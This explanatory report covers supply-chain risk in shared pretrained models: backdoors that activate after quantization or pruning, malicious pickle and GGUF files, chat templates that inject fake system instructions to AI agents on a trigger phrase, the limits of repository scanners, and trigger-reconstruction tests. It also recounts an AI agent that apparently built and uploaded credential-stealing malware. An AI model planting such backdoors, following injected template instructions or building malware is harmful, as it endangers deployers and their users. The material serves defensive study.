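# Supply-chain risk in shared pretrained models: the trainer, the tester and the deployer

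## The trainer, the tester and the deployer

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that one party has trained on a large dataset and shared for others to use or adapt. Sharing saves a great deal of work. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on tampered models, reports that training an image-recognition network takes weeks on many processors, while adapting a finished one often takes a few hours on a single graphics card. But people who download a model run something they did not make and mostly cannot interpret. Supply-chain risk here is the chance that harm enters a product through a model that somebody else produced, altered or swapped.

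The trainer produces and publishes the model. The tester, which may be the site that hosts the model or an independent service, checks the published model for security. The deployer downloads the model, usually changes it, and puts it to use. Much of the difficulty arises because the tester examines the model before the deployer changes it.

### What a published model consists of

A model's behavior depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to shrink the gap between the model's outputs and the correct answers. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means passing an input through layers of arithmetic that use them. A model with 8 billion weights is essentially a list of 8 billion numbers, with no explanatory comments and no line that a reader could identify as the cause of a given answer.

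Most sharing happens through repositories, public sites where anyone can download models. The largest is Hugging Face, which had 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing which model descends from which, put the number at 2.9 million by July. Each model has its own folder, which, according to Wu and colleagues, usually holds one or more weight files (with endings such as .bin or .safetensors), a configuration file with the settings for building the network, and a README file known as the model card. The publisher uses the model card to explain what the model is for and how to use it, often under a header of metadata such as the license and the training datasets.

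Hugging Face keeps the folder under Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code. To update a model, a publisher pushes a new commit (a recorded change) to the same folder, according to Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions*, and the earlier versions remain available. A deployer can request a particular version by its commit hash, an identifier for that commit, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows. A model's name therefore covers a series of artifacts (an artifact is the exact set of files that makes up one version), so two deployers who download a model under the same name a month apart may have different weights.

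The rest of the folder gives a deployer limited help. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a model card for 67% of them. The metadata field that names a model's parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models had no documented parentage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of the site's downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

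A deployer also cannot assume that many other users have examined the model. Wu and colleagues excluded recent uploads and very small models, and of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 (about 7%) had two or more likes. Likes are a poor measure of scrutiny, but the low numbers suggest that few people have looked closely at the typical model.

### What deployers do to a model

Adaptation means any change to a model after testing. In fine-tuning, the deployer trains the model further on their own data, which changes some or all of its weights. An adapter, which takes less compute to train, is a small file of additional weights that is loaded with the base model and changes its behavior without altering the base weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, with no further training.

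Quantization and pruning make a model smaller. Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, give the usual rule: divide the weight by a scale factor *s*, round to the nearest whole number, and add an offset *z*, so that

Q(X) = round(X / s) + z.

A simple way to store weights in 8 bits is to set *z* to zero and the scale factor *s* to the range of the weights divided by 2⁸. Suppose the weights in one layer run from −1 to 1, and one of them is 0.4137. With 8 bits, the scale factor is 0.0078 and the stored number converts back to 0.4141. With 4 bits, the range is divided by 2⁴, so the scale factor is 0.125 and the stored number converts back to 0.375, an error about a hundred times larger. (Practical 4-bit methods choose their scale factors more cleverly, but they must still fit every weight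 into sixteen levels.) Using fewer bits saves memory and makes the model faster. Tian and colleagues cite a two- to threefold speedup on mobile processors from converting 32-bit weights to 8-bit integers.

Pruning removes weights or groups of weights that look unimportant, commonly because their values are close to zero. Some tools decide how much to cut from each layer, given a target such as a minimum accuracy. People typically judge all kinds of compression this way, by checking whether the smaller model still does well on ordinary inputs. A good score doesn't show how compression has affected the model's behavior on unusual inputs.

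These changes are routine. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 published derivatives across five generations. The base model had eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants of their own. Across the site, Longpre and colleagues found that the use of quantization had grown fivefold as models grew larger. They also found a new layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the end users, made up of organizations that quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Constellation Research, quoting a 2026 report by Hugging Face, gives the example of Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds and ranks as the third-largest source of derivatives.

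"Trainer" and "deployer" are roles, and one organization can hold both. An intermediary that quantizes a model and uploads the result is a deployer of the original and a trainer to everyone who downloads the copy. The copy is a new artifact, and any check on the original predates the quantization.

### Backdoor, trigger and attack success rate

A backdoor is hidden behavior, planted in a model, that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a detector on a set of 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs) and planted a backdoor in it. The trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The detector recognized unmarked stop signs about as well as a detector without the backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit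 signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labeled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

That 90.3% is an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behavior appears. Tian and colleagues count only images that carry the trigger and exclude those already in the attacker's target class, since correctly labeling a speed-limit sign isn't evidence that the attack worked. A high attack success rate is bad for the deployer, and only someone who knows the trigger can measure it directly.

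Average accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 90.0% for the clean detector to 89.3% for the one with the yellow-square backdoor. With a different trigger, a small picture of a bomb, the average fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately and had a clean model for comparison might have noticed a problem, but would have had no reason to suspect a sticker.

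### From two parties to three

Gu and colleagues described a world with two parties in it, a trainer and a user. The user either pays the trainer to train a model or downloads one from a repository. The user does not fully trust the trainer and so runs a check on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training. If A is the model's accuracy on the held-out set D and a* is the lowest accuracy that the user will tolerate, the user accepts the model when

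A(model, D) ≥ a*.

A backdoored model passes this check because accuracy on D is averaged over ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger. A larger held-out set from the same source wouldn't contain it either. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues planted ninety versions of a one-pixel backdoor, one for every pair of true digit and false answer. The error rate on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the model without a backdoor.

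They also tested what happens when the user adapts the model. They took a backdoored detector for U.S. signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network that had started from a U.S. model with no backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the comparison network. Retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it, and a user who checked only accuracy on ordinary signs would not have noticed it.

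Nobody in this two-party picture tests the model for the user, and the repositories of the time did little to help. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, which listed 39 of them. Many entries carried a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which let users confirm that their download matched what the publisher had posted. But 22 entries had none. In one case the posted hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under that model mentioned it. Gu and colleagues guessed that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Even so, the lack of comment indicates that users paid little attention to the only check available.

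Tian and colleagues expanded the scenario to three parties. A malicious trainer publishes a model. A tester, either the repository's maintainer or an independent service, examines it with the best available detection methods. A deployer then downloads the model, compresses it to fit a small device, confirms that it is still accurate, and ships it. The deployer runs no security tests, either because they trust the tester or because they lack the expertise. Tian and colleagues conceded that repositories did not commonly test for backdoors in 2021, but they expected this to change. They also assumed, "optimistically" in their word, that strong detection methods would arrive. They made this assumption, which favors the defense, to show that even a good test can miss a backdoor when the tester examines the original model and the deployer uses a compressed one.

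| Party | Knows | Controls | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | The training data, any trigger, and which compression tools are popular | The whole training process and the published files | The deployer's exact settings and private data |
| Tester | The published files and the current detection methods | Which tests to run on those files | How training went, and what the deployer will do next |
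| Deployer | The task, their own data and the final settings | The adaptation, and any test on its result | How training went, and how the model behaves on a trigger they never try |

The trainer does not know how the deployer will compress the model, but a guess is likely to be close because a few standard tools dominate compression.

Four conditions define the attack. Write f for the published model and f̂ for the compressed one, x for an ordinary input with correct answer y, x_tr for the same input with the trigger added, and t for the answer that the attacker wants. The trainer aims for

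f(x) = y,  f̂(x) = y,  f(x_tr) = y,  f̂(x_tr) = t.

The tester works only with f, which gives the right answer with or without the trigger, so even a tester who knew the trigger and tried it would find nothing wrong. The deployer works with f̂ but tests it only on ordinary inputs. No one checks f̂(x_tr), the only case in which the backdoor's behavior appears. This is an adaptation-activated backdoor, which is inactive in the published model and becomes active once the deployer adapts the model. Tian and colleagues built working ones for both quantization and pruning.

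The trainer need not be the villain. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, an entry in a guide to AI security threats, lists other ways in: stolen credentials, insiders, compromised components, tampering while someone builds or packages the files. In those cases an honest trainer's name sits on files that the trainer did not make. The division of roles survives the change, since the tester and the deployer see no more than before. (Contracts and statutes divide the parties along somewhat different lines.)

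### Code in the files, behavior in the weights

RAND notes that an attacker can put malicious functionality in a model's weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. For interpreting a test result, the useful distinction is between two kinds of harm.

One risk is code that runs when a program loads the model. Some weight formats can carry program instructions along with the numbers, and some models come with their own scripts. If this code is malicious, the damage happens on the deployer's machine as the file opens, before the model processes any input. As with other malware, the code might steal passwords or open a remote connection to the attacker. File scanning, which checks model files for such code, addresses this risk. Hugging Face lists malware scanning among its security features.

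The other kind is behavior encoded in the weights themselves. The stop-sign detector had a standard architecture and contained no hostile code. Its files held the expected type and quantity of numbers, so a malware scanner would find nothing in them. The harm occurs only when the model runs on an input containing the trigger and gives a wrong answer.

A model can have either problem without the other, so a clean result for one is no evidence about the other. People easily confuse the two because a repository's page may display a single reassuring mark beside the model's name.

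### Three questions about a test result

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its customer-service staff. It chooses an 8-billion-parameter language model on Hugging Face, sees on the model's page that the file scan found nothing wrong, and downloads the model by name without recording the commit. The published weights are 16 bits each, or about 16 gigabytes in total. The company fine-tunes the model on its own past conversations, then quantizes the result to 4 bits, which shrinks it to roughly 4 gigabytes and lets it run on a cheaper graphics card. Staff test the 4-bit model on a few hundred typical customer questions, like the answers, and deploy it.

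The company has now handled three models: the published one, the fine-tuned one and the 4-bit one. It would have to ask three questions to learn how far the clean scan applies to the model in service.

A scan result applies only to the files the scanner read. If the publisher pushed a new commit between the scan and the download, the company may have files that the scan did not cover. The company cannot easily find out, because it kept no record of the commit.

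The clean scan result is evidence against only one threat, code that runs when the model is loaded. The result would have been just as clean if the trainer had planted a backdoor that makes the assistant approve a refund whenever a customer uses a certain odd phrase.

It also matters which form of the model the tester examined. This is separate from the artifact question of whether the company received the files that the tester saw, because it concerns changes that the company made itself, deliberately and for good reasons. The scanner read 16-bit weights from before fine-tuning, but the customers are using 4-bit weights from after it. Tian and colleagues conclude that security testing should happen after compression, on the model exactly as it will run. The deployer would then have to do the testing, although by Tian and colleagues' own account the deployer is the party least likely to know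 how.

The same questions apply to the staff's trial run, which does better on two of them because the staff tried the right artifact in the right form. But they tested for poor answers to typical questions, as in the accuracy check of 2017, and none of them had any reason to type the odd phrase.

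## How repositories scan model files

The customer-service company saw a clean result from software that inspects a model's files for harmful code. Hugging Face runs such software on every upload and shows the findings of several scanners, both its own and other companies'. How much a clean result means depends partly on the file format, since only some formats can carry code that runs on loading, and partly on how the scanner tells harmful files from harmless but unusual ones.

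### Why loading a model can run code

A running program holds a model in memory as linked objects, such as arrays of weights and the layers that use them. Saving the model converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, and loading it rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Python, the main programming language for machine learning, has a standard module, pickle, that does both.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and Python carries them out in order as it reads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) sorts the security-relevant instructions into three groups. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name from the Python libraries on the computer. Invocation instructions call it, with arguments stored in the file. Alteration instructions change an object that already exists. Legitimate model files need these instructions. To restore one layer's weights,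 for instance, a file may import the function that rebuilds an array and call it with the array's size and contents. But the format does not limit files to harmless functions, so a malicious file can import and call the function that passes commands to the operating system, which runs them with the permissions of whoever is loading the model.

Safetensors, a newer format, holds only data. A header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the numbers follow. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. As Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the loader also rejects any file that the listed arrays do not fill exactly, so a file with anything appended to the end will not load.

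GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, is also a data format, but a less strict one, because its loaders ignore anything after the last array. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template runs in a restricted environment and cannot normally reach the operating system, but it can add words the user never sees. Models in safetensors and pickle formats have the same kind of template in a separate file.

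*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats of five widely used machine-learning frameworks. The table combines the paper's assessment of the pickle, TensorFlow and Keras formats with the properties of GGUF and safetensors.

| Format | What the file holds | Can the file run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (including many PyTorch .bin files) | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, by design, unless the loader restricts the instructions |
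| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive (.keras) | Weights and a description of the layers, sometimes with custom Python code | The default "safe mode" is meant to block it; without safe mode, yes |
| GGUF | Weights, metadata and a chat template | Not on loading; the template runs with each prompt, under restrictions |
| Safetensors | Weights and a header | No |

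Storing weights in a data format removes the most direct route of attack but does not make the whole download safe. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loaders advertised as secure. A repository may also include Python scripts alongside a safe weight file, and these scripts run if the deployer agrees to run the model's own code.

Pickle remains common despite the alternatives. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

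### What happens to an upload

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit a trainer pushes triggers a malware scan of every file in the repository, including pickle weight files, configuration files and model cards. The scans use ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Each result applies only to the version of the files that was scanned.

The weight file also goes through Hugging Face's pickle scanner, which uses PickleScan. According to *Models Are Codes* (2024), the scanner extracts and examines the list of functions and classes that the file would import, but does not load the model or analyze what the code would do with those imports. In the sample that Qin and colleagues collected, each PickleScan result was labeled "safe", "caution" or "unsafe".

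Other companies then check the files with their own tools. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers the files of public repositories and looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on that company. JFrog's scanner takes a different approach. Code inside a model file is often harmless, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes, so when the scanner finds code it parses it and looks for malicious use. Since October 2025, users have also seen results from VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files. VirusTotal (2025) says that a user browsing a file on Hugging Face can follow a link from an unsafe verdict to the full public report. (The arrangement has a use after an incident too: HiddenLayer, a security company, mentions that the files from a set of repositories in its analysis of an intrusion remained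 available to VirusTotal subscribers because Hugging Face had uploaded them there.)

A file that has finished the malware scan carries a badge, either "ok" or "infected". If a file has no badge, the scan may be waiting to start, may still be running, or may have failed. Hugging Face says that scanning can take a few minutes, so a new upload without a badge may just need more time. If a file is several months old and has no badge, something probably went wrong, but the user can't tell what from the missing badge alone.

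Missing scan results are fairly common for pickle files. Qin and colleagues identified 10,125 files whose names suggested that they might contain pickle data. Hugging Face had no valid pickle-scan result for 1,266 of them. The researchers checked those files themselves and found that 685 were pickle-based, about 7% of all the pickle-based files in the sample. The most popular of the 685, from IBM's Granite account, had 2.6 million downloads a month.

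If the malware scan marks any file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove the file. It does not say that it blocks downloads. Its pages on malware scanning, Protect AI and JFrog also give no rule for combining the scanners' verdicts, such as a majority vote. Users see the separate findings and have to decide what a disagreement means.

Agreement among scanners can also mislead. The heise online news report *Hugging Face* describes two models that contained malicious code but triggered no warning. Protect AI and ClamAV found no problem, and the pickle scanner apparently did not recognize the file as a pickle. Someone glancing at the page would have seen two clean results and no warning, even though one of the three checks had never examined the code.

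Other repositories offer less scanning. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for user-contributed models at Kaggle, which relies mainly on isolating the notebooks where users run models. PyTorch Hub does not store models itself and points users to code on GitHub.

### What counts as suspicious

*4M Models Scanned* reports that Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025 and flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. This total is not a count of attacks, because Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, treats any ability to run arbitrary code as a risk, whatever the author intended. A model that uses a custom component for good reasons can therefore be counted alongside one that steals passwords. Protect AI defends the policy on the ground that attackers can make harmful code look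 innocent.

The share of affected models isn't clear either, because Protect AI does not say whether the 51,700 are repositories or individual versions. The share would be 3.7% of the repositories scanned or 1.2% of the versions.

Researchers use narrower definitions, and they disagree among themselves. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) separates what a file can do from what it does. If a scanner flags a benign file for containing a construct that could run code, the paper counts the warning as a false alarm because the file does no harm, even though the capability is real. A company that refuses all executable content might welcome the same warning. These differences in definition explain some of the wide spread in published error rates.

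### Four ways to judge a file

The simplest method uses a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous, and the scanner flags any file that imports one of them. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, works this way. Blocklists are fast and tend not to flag ordinary files, but Python and its libraries offer many ways to do the same thing, so the list is always incomplete. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that researchers at Checkmarx found functions that could run code and were missing from PickleScan's blocklist. Lengthening the list only partly solves this. Ali and Case (2026) argue in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that the same function can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments.

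An allowlist names the acceptable functions and flags or rejects everything else, so it can stop an attack that nobody has seen before. Fickling, a scanner from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses one. So does PyTorch's restricted loading mode, the default since version 2.6, which accepts little beyond arrays and basic data types. Allowlists can also flag or reject harmless models that need something unusual.

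PickleBall (2025), a loader by Kellas and colleagues, tries to reduce that drawback by reading the source code of each machine-learning library and working out which functions its models need. In its evaluation, it blocked the malicious files but also failed to load 51 of 252 benign models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family of object detectors. Qin and colleagues explain that these models use customized functions, some of them potentially harmful, to rebuild parts of the detector. A list of function names can't allow such a function in benign models while blocking it in malicious ones.

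PickleScan combines a blocklist with an allowlist. This fits Hugging Face's three labels, where "caution" presumably covers imports on neither list.

Data-flow analysis examines how a file uses the functions it imports by tracing values from their source to the point where the program acts on them. For example, a call that opens a file is worrying if the path leads to the user's stored passwords, but not if it leads to the model's own vocabulary. Ali and Case describe an earlier system, MalHug, which applied this kind of tracing to suspicious code from Hugging Face and identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, simulates a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the sensitive ones. It extracts the states in which something risky could happen, and an automated analysis then assesses whether the surrounding steps look like part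 of rebuilding a model.

Runtime observation means loading the model in an isolated environment and recording its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. Harmful calls are hard to pick out because loading an ordinary PyTorch model can produce thousands of calls, nearly all from the framework itself. Ali and Case report that in one earlier attempt, 84% of the models flagged were false alarms. Their system, ModelShield, labels each call with the model operation that caused it and compares the resulting sequences with 195 known attack patterns. It also runs the model on a synthetic input, because some harmful code waits until the model is in use.

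Running the file shows what its code does, but misses any payload that stays dormant during the scan. Ali and Case accept that they still need static analysis (inspecting a file without executing it) for such cases. Running the file is also slower. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds.

### How well the scanners perform

Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious and 252 benign pickle models to evaluate PickleBall. PickleScan caught 79 of the malicious models (94%) and flagged 16 of the benign ones (6%).

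PickleScan did worse on recent uploads. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models that had appeared on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. PickleScan detected 56% of them, ModelScan 29%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, 93%. Two of the 41 were what Ali and Case call real-world malware. One, which gave an attacker remote control of the machine, went undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times by the time they found it.

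These percentages compare the other scanners with ModelShield. They don't measure how many malicious models ModelShield itself missed, since any it missed would not be among the 41. They probably also reflect differences in format, because PickleScan concentrates on pickle files while ModelShield handles 36 formats. Even so, one scanner caught 94% of an established test collection but 56% of a fresh one, which is some reason to doubt that the established collection is a good guide to new attacks.

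Neither measurement shows what happens when a scanner reaches no conclusion. Lan and colleagues at eBay studied this using 170 synthetic files, grouped into 145 families so that renamed copies would not count as separate evidence. They knew the correct classification for 135 families, 70 malicious and 65 benign. The other ten families contained deliberately malformed files.

The usual accuracy measures leave out files on which a scanner gives no verdict. Lan and colleagues therefore also report a decision rate. With TP and FP for correct and false alarms, TN and FN for correct and false all-clears, and N for the number of families with a known answer, it is

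decision rate = (TP + FP + TN + FN) / N.

For ModelScan this comes to (22 + 0 + 45 + 0) / 135, or 49.6%. Every verdict it gave was right, so by the usual measure it detected 100% of malicious families. But it gave verdicts on only 22 of the 70 malicious families, so its detection rate across all 70 was 31%. Its scans of the other 48 were incomplete, and a repository that showed incomplete scans as "no threats found" would have passed them.

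ModelAudit and Fickling detected all 48 of those families, but ModelAudit also flagged 60 of 65 benign families, and Fickling flagged all 50 on which it gave a verdict. Both reacted to harmless files that used custom pickle instructions. A scanner that flags nearly everything will catch most malicious files even if it cannot tell them from harmless ones. Combining scanners can catch more malicious files, but it does not remove the false alarms. When Lan and colleagues treated a file as suspicious if any of the three scanners flagged it, the combination caught all 70 malicious families but still flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones, as ModelAudit did alone.

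The corpus was artificial, and many of its benign files were built to contain unusual instructions, so the 92% false-alarm rate doesn't predict the rate for ordinary downloads. The gap between how accurate a scanner's verdicts are and how often it produces one probably carries over better. Qin and colleagues found the same problem when they tested real scanners on published attacks. In one group of malicious files, packed in ways the scanners did not handle, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of the files.

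| Test files | Scanner | Malicious files caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall collection | PickleScan | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| Models that ModelShield found in spring 2026 (Ali and Case) | PickleScan | 56% of 41 | Not part of this comparison |
| Same 41 models | ModelAudit | 93% of 41 | Not part of this comparison |
| Synthetic families (Lan and colleagues) | ModelScan | 22 of 70 (48 without a verdict) | 0 of 65 (20 without a verdict) |
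| Same synthetic families | ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| Recent popular models (Qin and colleagues) | PickleScan | Not part of this comparison | 177 of 706 |

In the last row, PickleScan's false-alarm rate is 25.1%, four times its rate on the PickleBall files. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of files. The sample size of 706 matches the sum of two groups in the study, the 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and the 21 that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" but Qin and colleagues treated as benign. Since Hugging Face uses PickleScan, running it again on those 21 was bound to produce 21 false alarms. The other 156 false alarms came from the files with no scan result, which are unlikely to be typical. The sample contained none of the 5,840 files labeled "safe".

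So the 25.1% describes PickleScan's performance on awkward files. The same 177 alarms would be about 2% of all 9,544 pickle files in the study. How a deployer treats the "caution" label matters even more, because Hugging Face had put it on 2,998 files, and counting these as alarms too would bring the total to a third of all the files. Reading either figure as a false-alarm rate assumes that nearly all of these popular files are benign.

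Qin and colleagues report much better numbers for DITTO. On a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it scanned every file, detected every malicious model, and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the benign ones, or about seven files. PickleScan raised 16 false alarms on a benign set only a quarter as large. However, the team that built DITTO also built the benchmark, which includes a type of attack they discovered. The result supports looking at how a file uses its imports, but an outside test on new uploads would be more convincing.

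### What turned up in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. He reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the following day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, so the five amount to about one in 45,000. The scanning tool that Düzgün released looks for hidden data and tampered chat templates in GGUF files, not for malicious pickle files, so five is not an estimate of all malicious models on the site.

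One account, Mir2k, published two language models with a Windows program hidden in a part of the file that loaders do not read. The program gave an attacker remote control of a computer, but it could not start by itself. A few days after the first upload, the account changed the chat templates so that the models began their replies with a command that would start the program if the user copied and ran it.

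The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a single model aimed at users of AI agents, which are programs that can carry out commands on a person's behalf. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the chat template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This is close to a backdoor with a trigger, except that the hidden behavior came from readable text in the template, not the weights.

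Faisal reports that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the files in Düzgün's tests. Pickle scanners look for dangerous imports, and these files contained no pickle instructions. The antivirus engines did not recognize the stored program. The templates contained no conventional malware, only text that would mislead a person or an agent. Düzgün acknowledges that the idea was not new; Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates in July 2025.

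The timing also shows why a scan result has to be tied to a specific commit. Someone who reviewed a Mir2k template on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong, but the later version had the same model name. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories after the report, by which time they had been downloaded 2,807 times, though fewer people may have been affected. Faisal found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, another model distributor.

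JFrog described a separate campaign two days before the Malspark scan, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings. On 24 November a new account published what appeared to be a tuned version of a Llama language model, but the repository contained code for stealing passwords and access keys instead of working weights. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The person directing the agent remains unidentified. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test set off the code, which sent the agent's API key and database password to a repository on Hugging Face.

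This first model carried its code in several places, including two pickle files. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The second model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had no weight file to examine. Its harmful code was in Python scripts, which run if a deployer allows a model to load its own code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone besides the agent had lost data.

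Neither campaign relied on anything a model had learned. JFrog's first model used pickle instructions, which Hugging Face's specialized scanner was built to examine. Its second model and the five that Düzgün found carried their harmful parts elsewhere. A deployer who chose safetensors would have avoided the hidden Windows program and the malicious pickles, but could still have received a tampered template or a harmful script from the same folder.

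### What a clean scan says about the weights

None of these methods examines what the model has learned. Blocklists and allowlists check function names, data-flow analysis tracks what code does with its inputs, and runtime observation records requests to the operating system. All of them would miss a backdoor like the one in the stop-sign detector. Even runtime observation would miss it, because the model makes the same system calls whether it labels a stop sign correctly or as a speed-limit sign.

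A partial exception is a backdoor that an attacker builds into a model's architecture, the arrangement of operations through which the input passes. Protect AI says Guardian can detect some of these backdoors in TensorFlow and ONNX files, which describe the operations explicitly. This check does not apply to the backdoors of Gu and colleagues or Tian and colleagues, because those need no extra operations.

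A trainer who has hidden a behavior in a model's weights does not need to put malicious code in the files as well. A backdoored model is therefore about as likely to pass a file scan as a clean one, so a pass gives the deployer almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

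## How testers search the weights for hidden behavior

To find a backdoor in the weights, a tester has to study how the model turns inputs into answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as separate from malware scanning.

Testers look for side effects of a backdoor that show up without the exact trigger, because trying inputs at random won't find the trigger. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 841 places for a four-by-four patch, and the patch can have more than 10¹¹⁵ colorings. The testers' methods differ mainly in which side effect they use and how much the tester must already know.

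### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues published *Neural Cleanse*, a test for backdoors in image classifiers that requires no knowledge of the trigger. Making a clean model label every picture as a stop sign would require repainting much of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor leading to "stop sign". For each class, the test finds the smallest patch that produces that label, then checks whether any of these patches is much smaller than the rest.

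The tester needs the model's weights, a set of correctly labeled clean images and a graphics card. For each class t, the search looks for a mask m, which sets how far the patch overwrites each pixel (from 0 to 1), and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colors. Applying the patch to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

and the search minimizes, over the clean images,

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|.

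The first term is small when the model f assigns the patched images to class t. The second is the sum of the mask values, which measures the size of the patch. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still pushed more than 99% of the images into class t.

Suppose a model has seven classes, and the smallest patches measure 12, 66, 72, 80, 84, 90 and 100 pixels. The median is 80. The distances from it are 68, 14, 8, 0, 4, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. Wang and colleagues multiply that 10 by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, and divide each distance by the result to get an anomaly index. For the 12-pixel patch, the index is 68 / 14.826, or 4.6. The test flags any unusually small patch with an index above 2. The next smallest patch, at 66 pixels, has an index of 0.9, so the test flags only the class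 with the 12-pixel patch.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The test also outputs the suspected target class and the reconstructed patch. In four of the models, the attacker's trigger was a white square, and the reconstruction was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the other two, made with a different attack, the reconstruction was in the wrong place and much smaller than the original, in one case 311 pixels instead of 3,481. A tester can therefore find a working trigger that differs from the attacker's.

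The search takes longer for models with more classes. Searching all 1,283 classes of one face-recognition model took 5.2 hours, but dropping unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours. The test also flagged 23 classes in that model that had no backdoor.

The outlier rule works only if one class stands out. It can miss a backdoor that changes every digit to the next one up, because every class is then a target. It can also miss a trigger spread faintly over the whole image, because the patch is then not small. With two classes the rule cannot work, because the two patch sizes are equally far from their median and each gets an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. A backdoor that stays inactive until the model is compressed, like those of Tian and colleagues, should leave no shortcut in the published model for the search to find.

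### Training a detector on other models

Xu, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid most of these assumptions in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). Their system, MNTD, learns from examples how backdoored models differ from clean ones. The tester needs a small set of clean data and must be able to send inputs to the suspect model and read its output scores, but does not need its weights.

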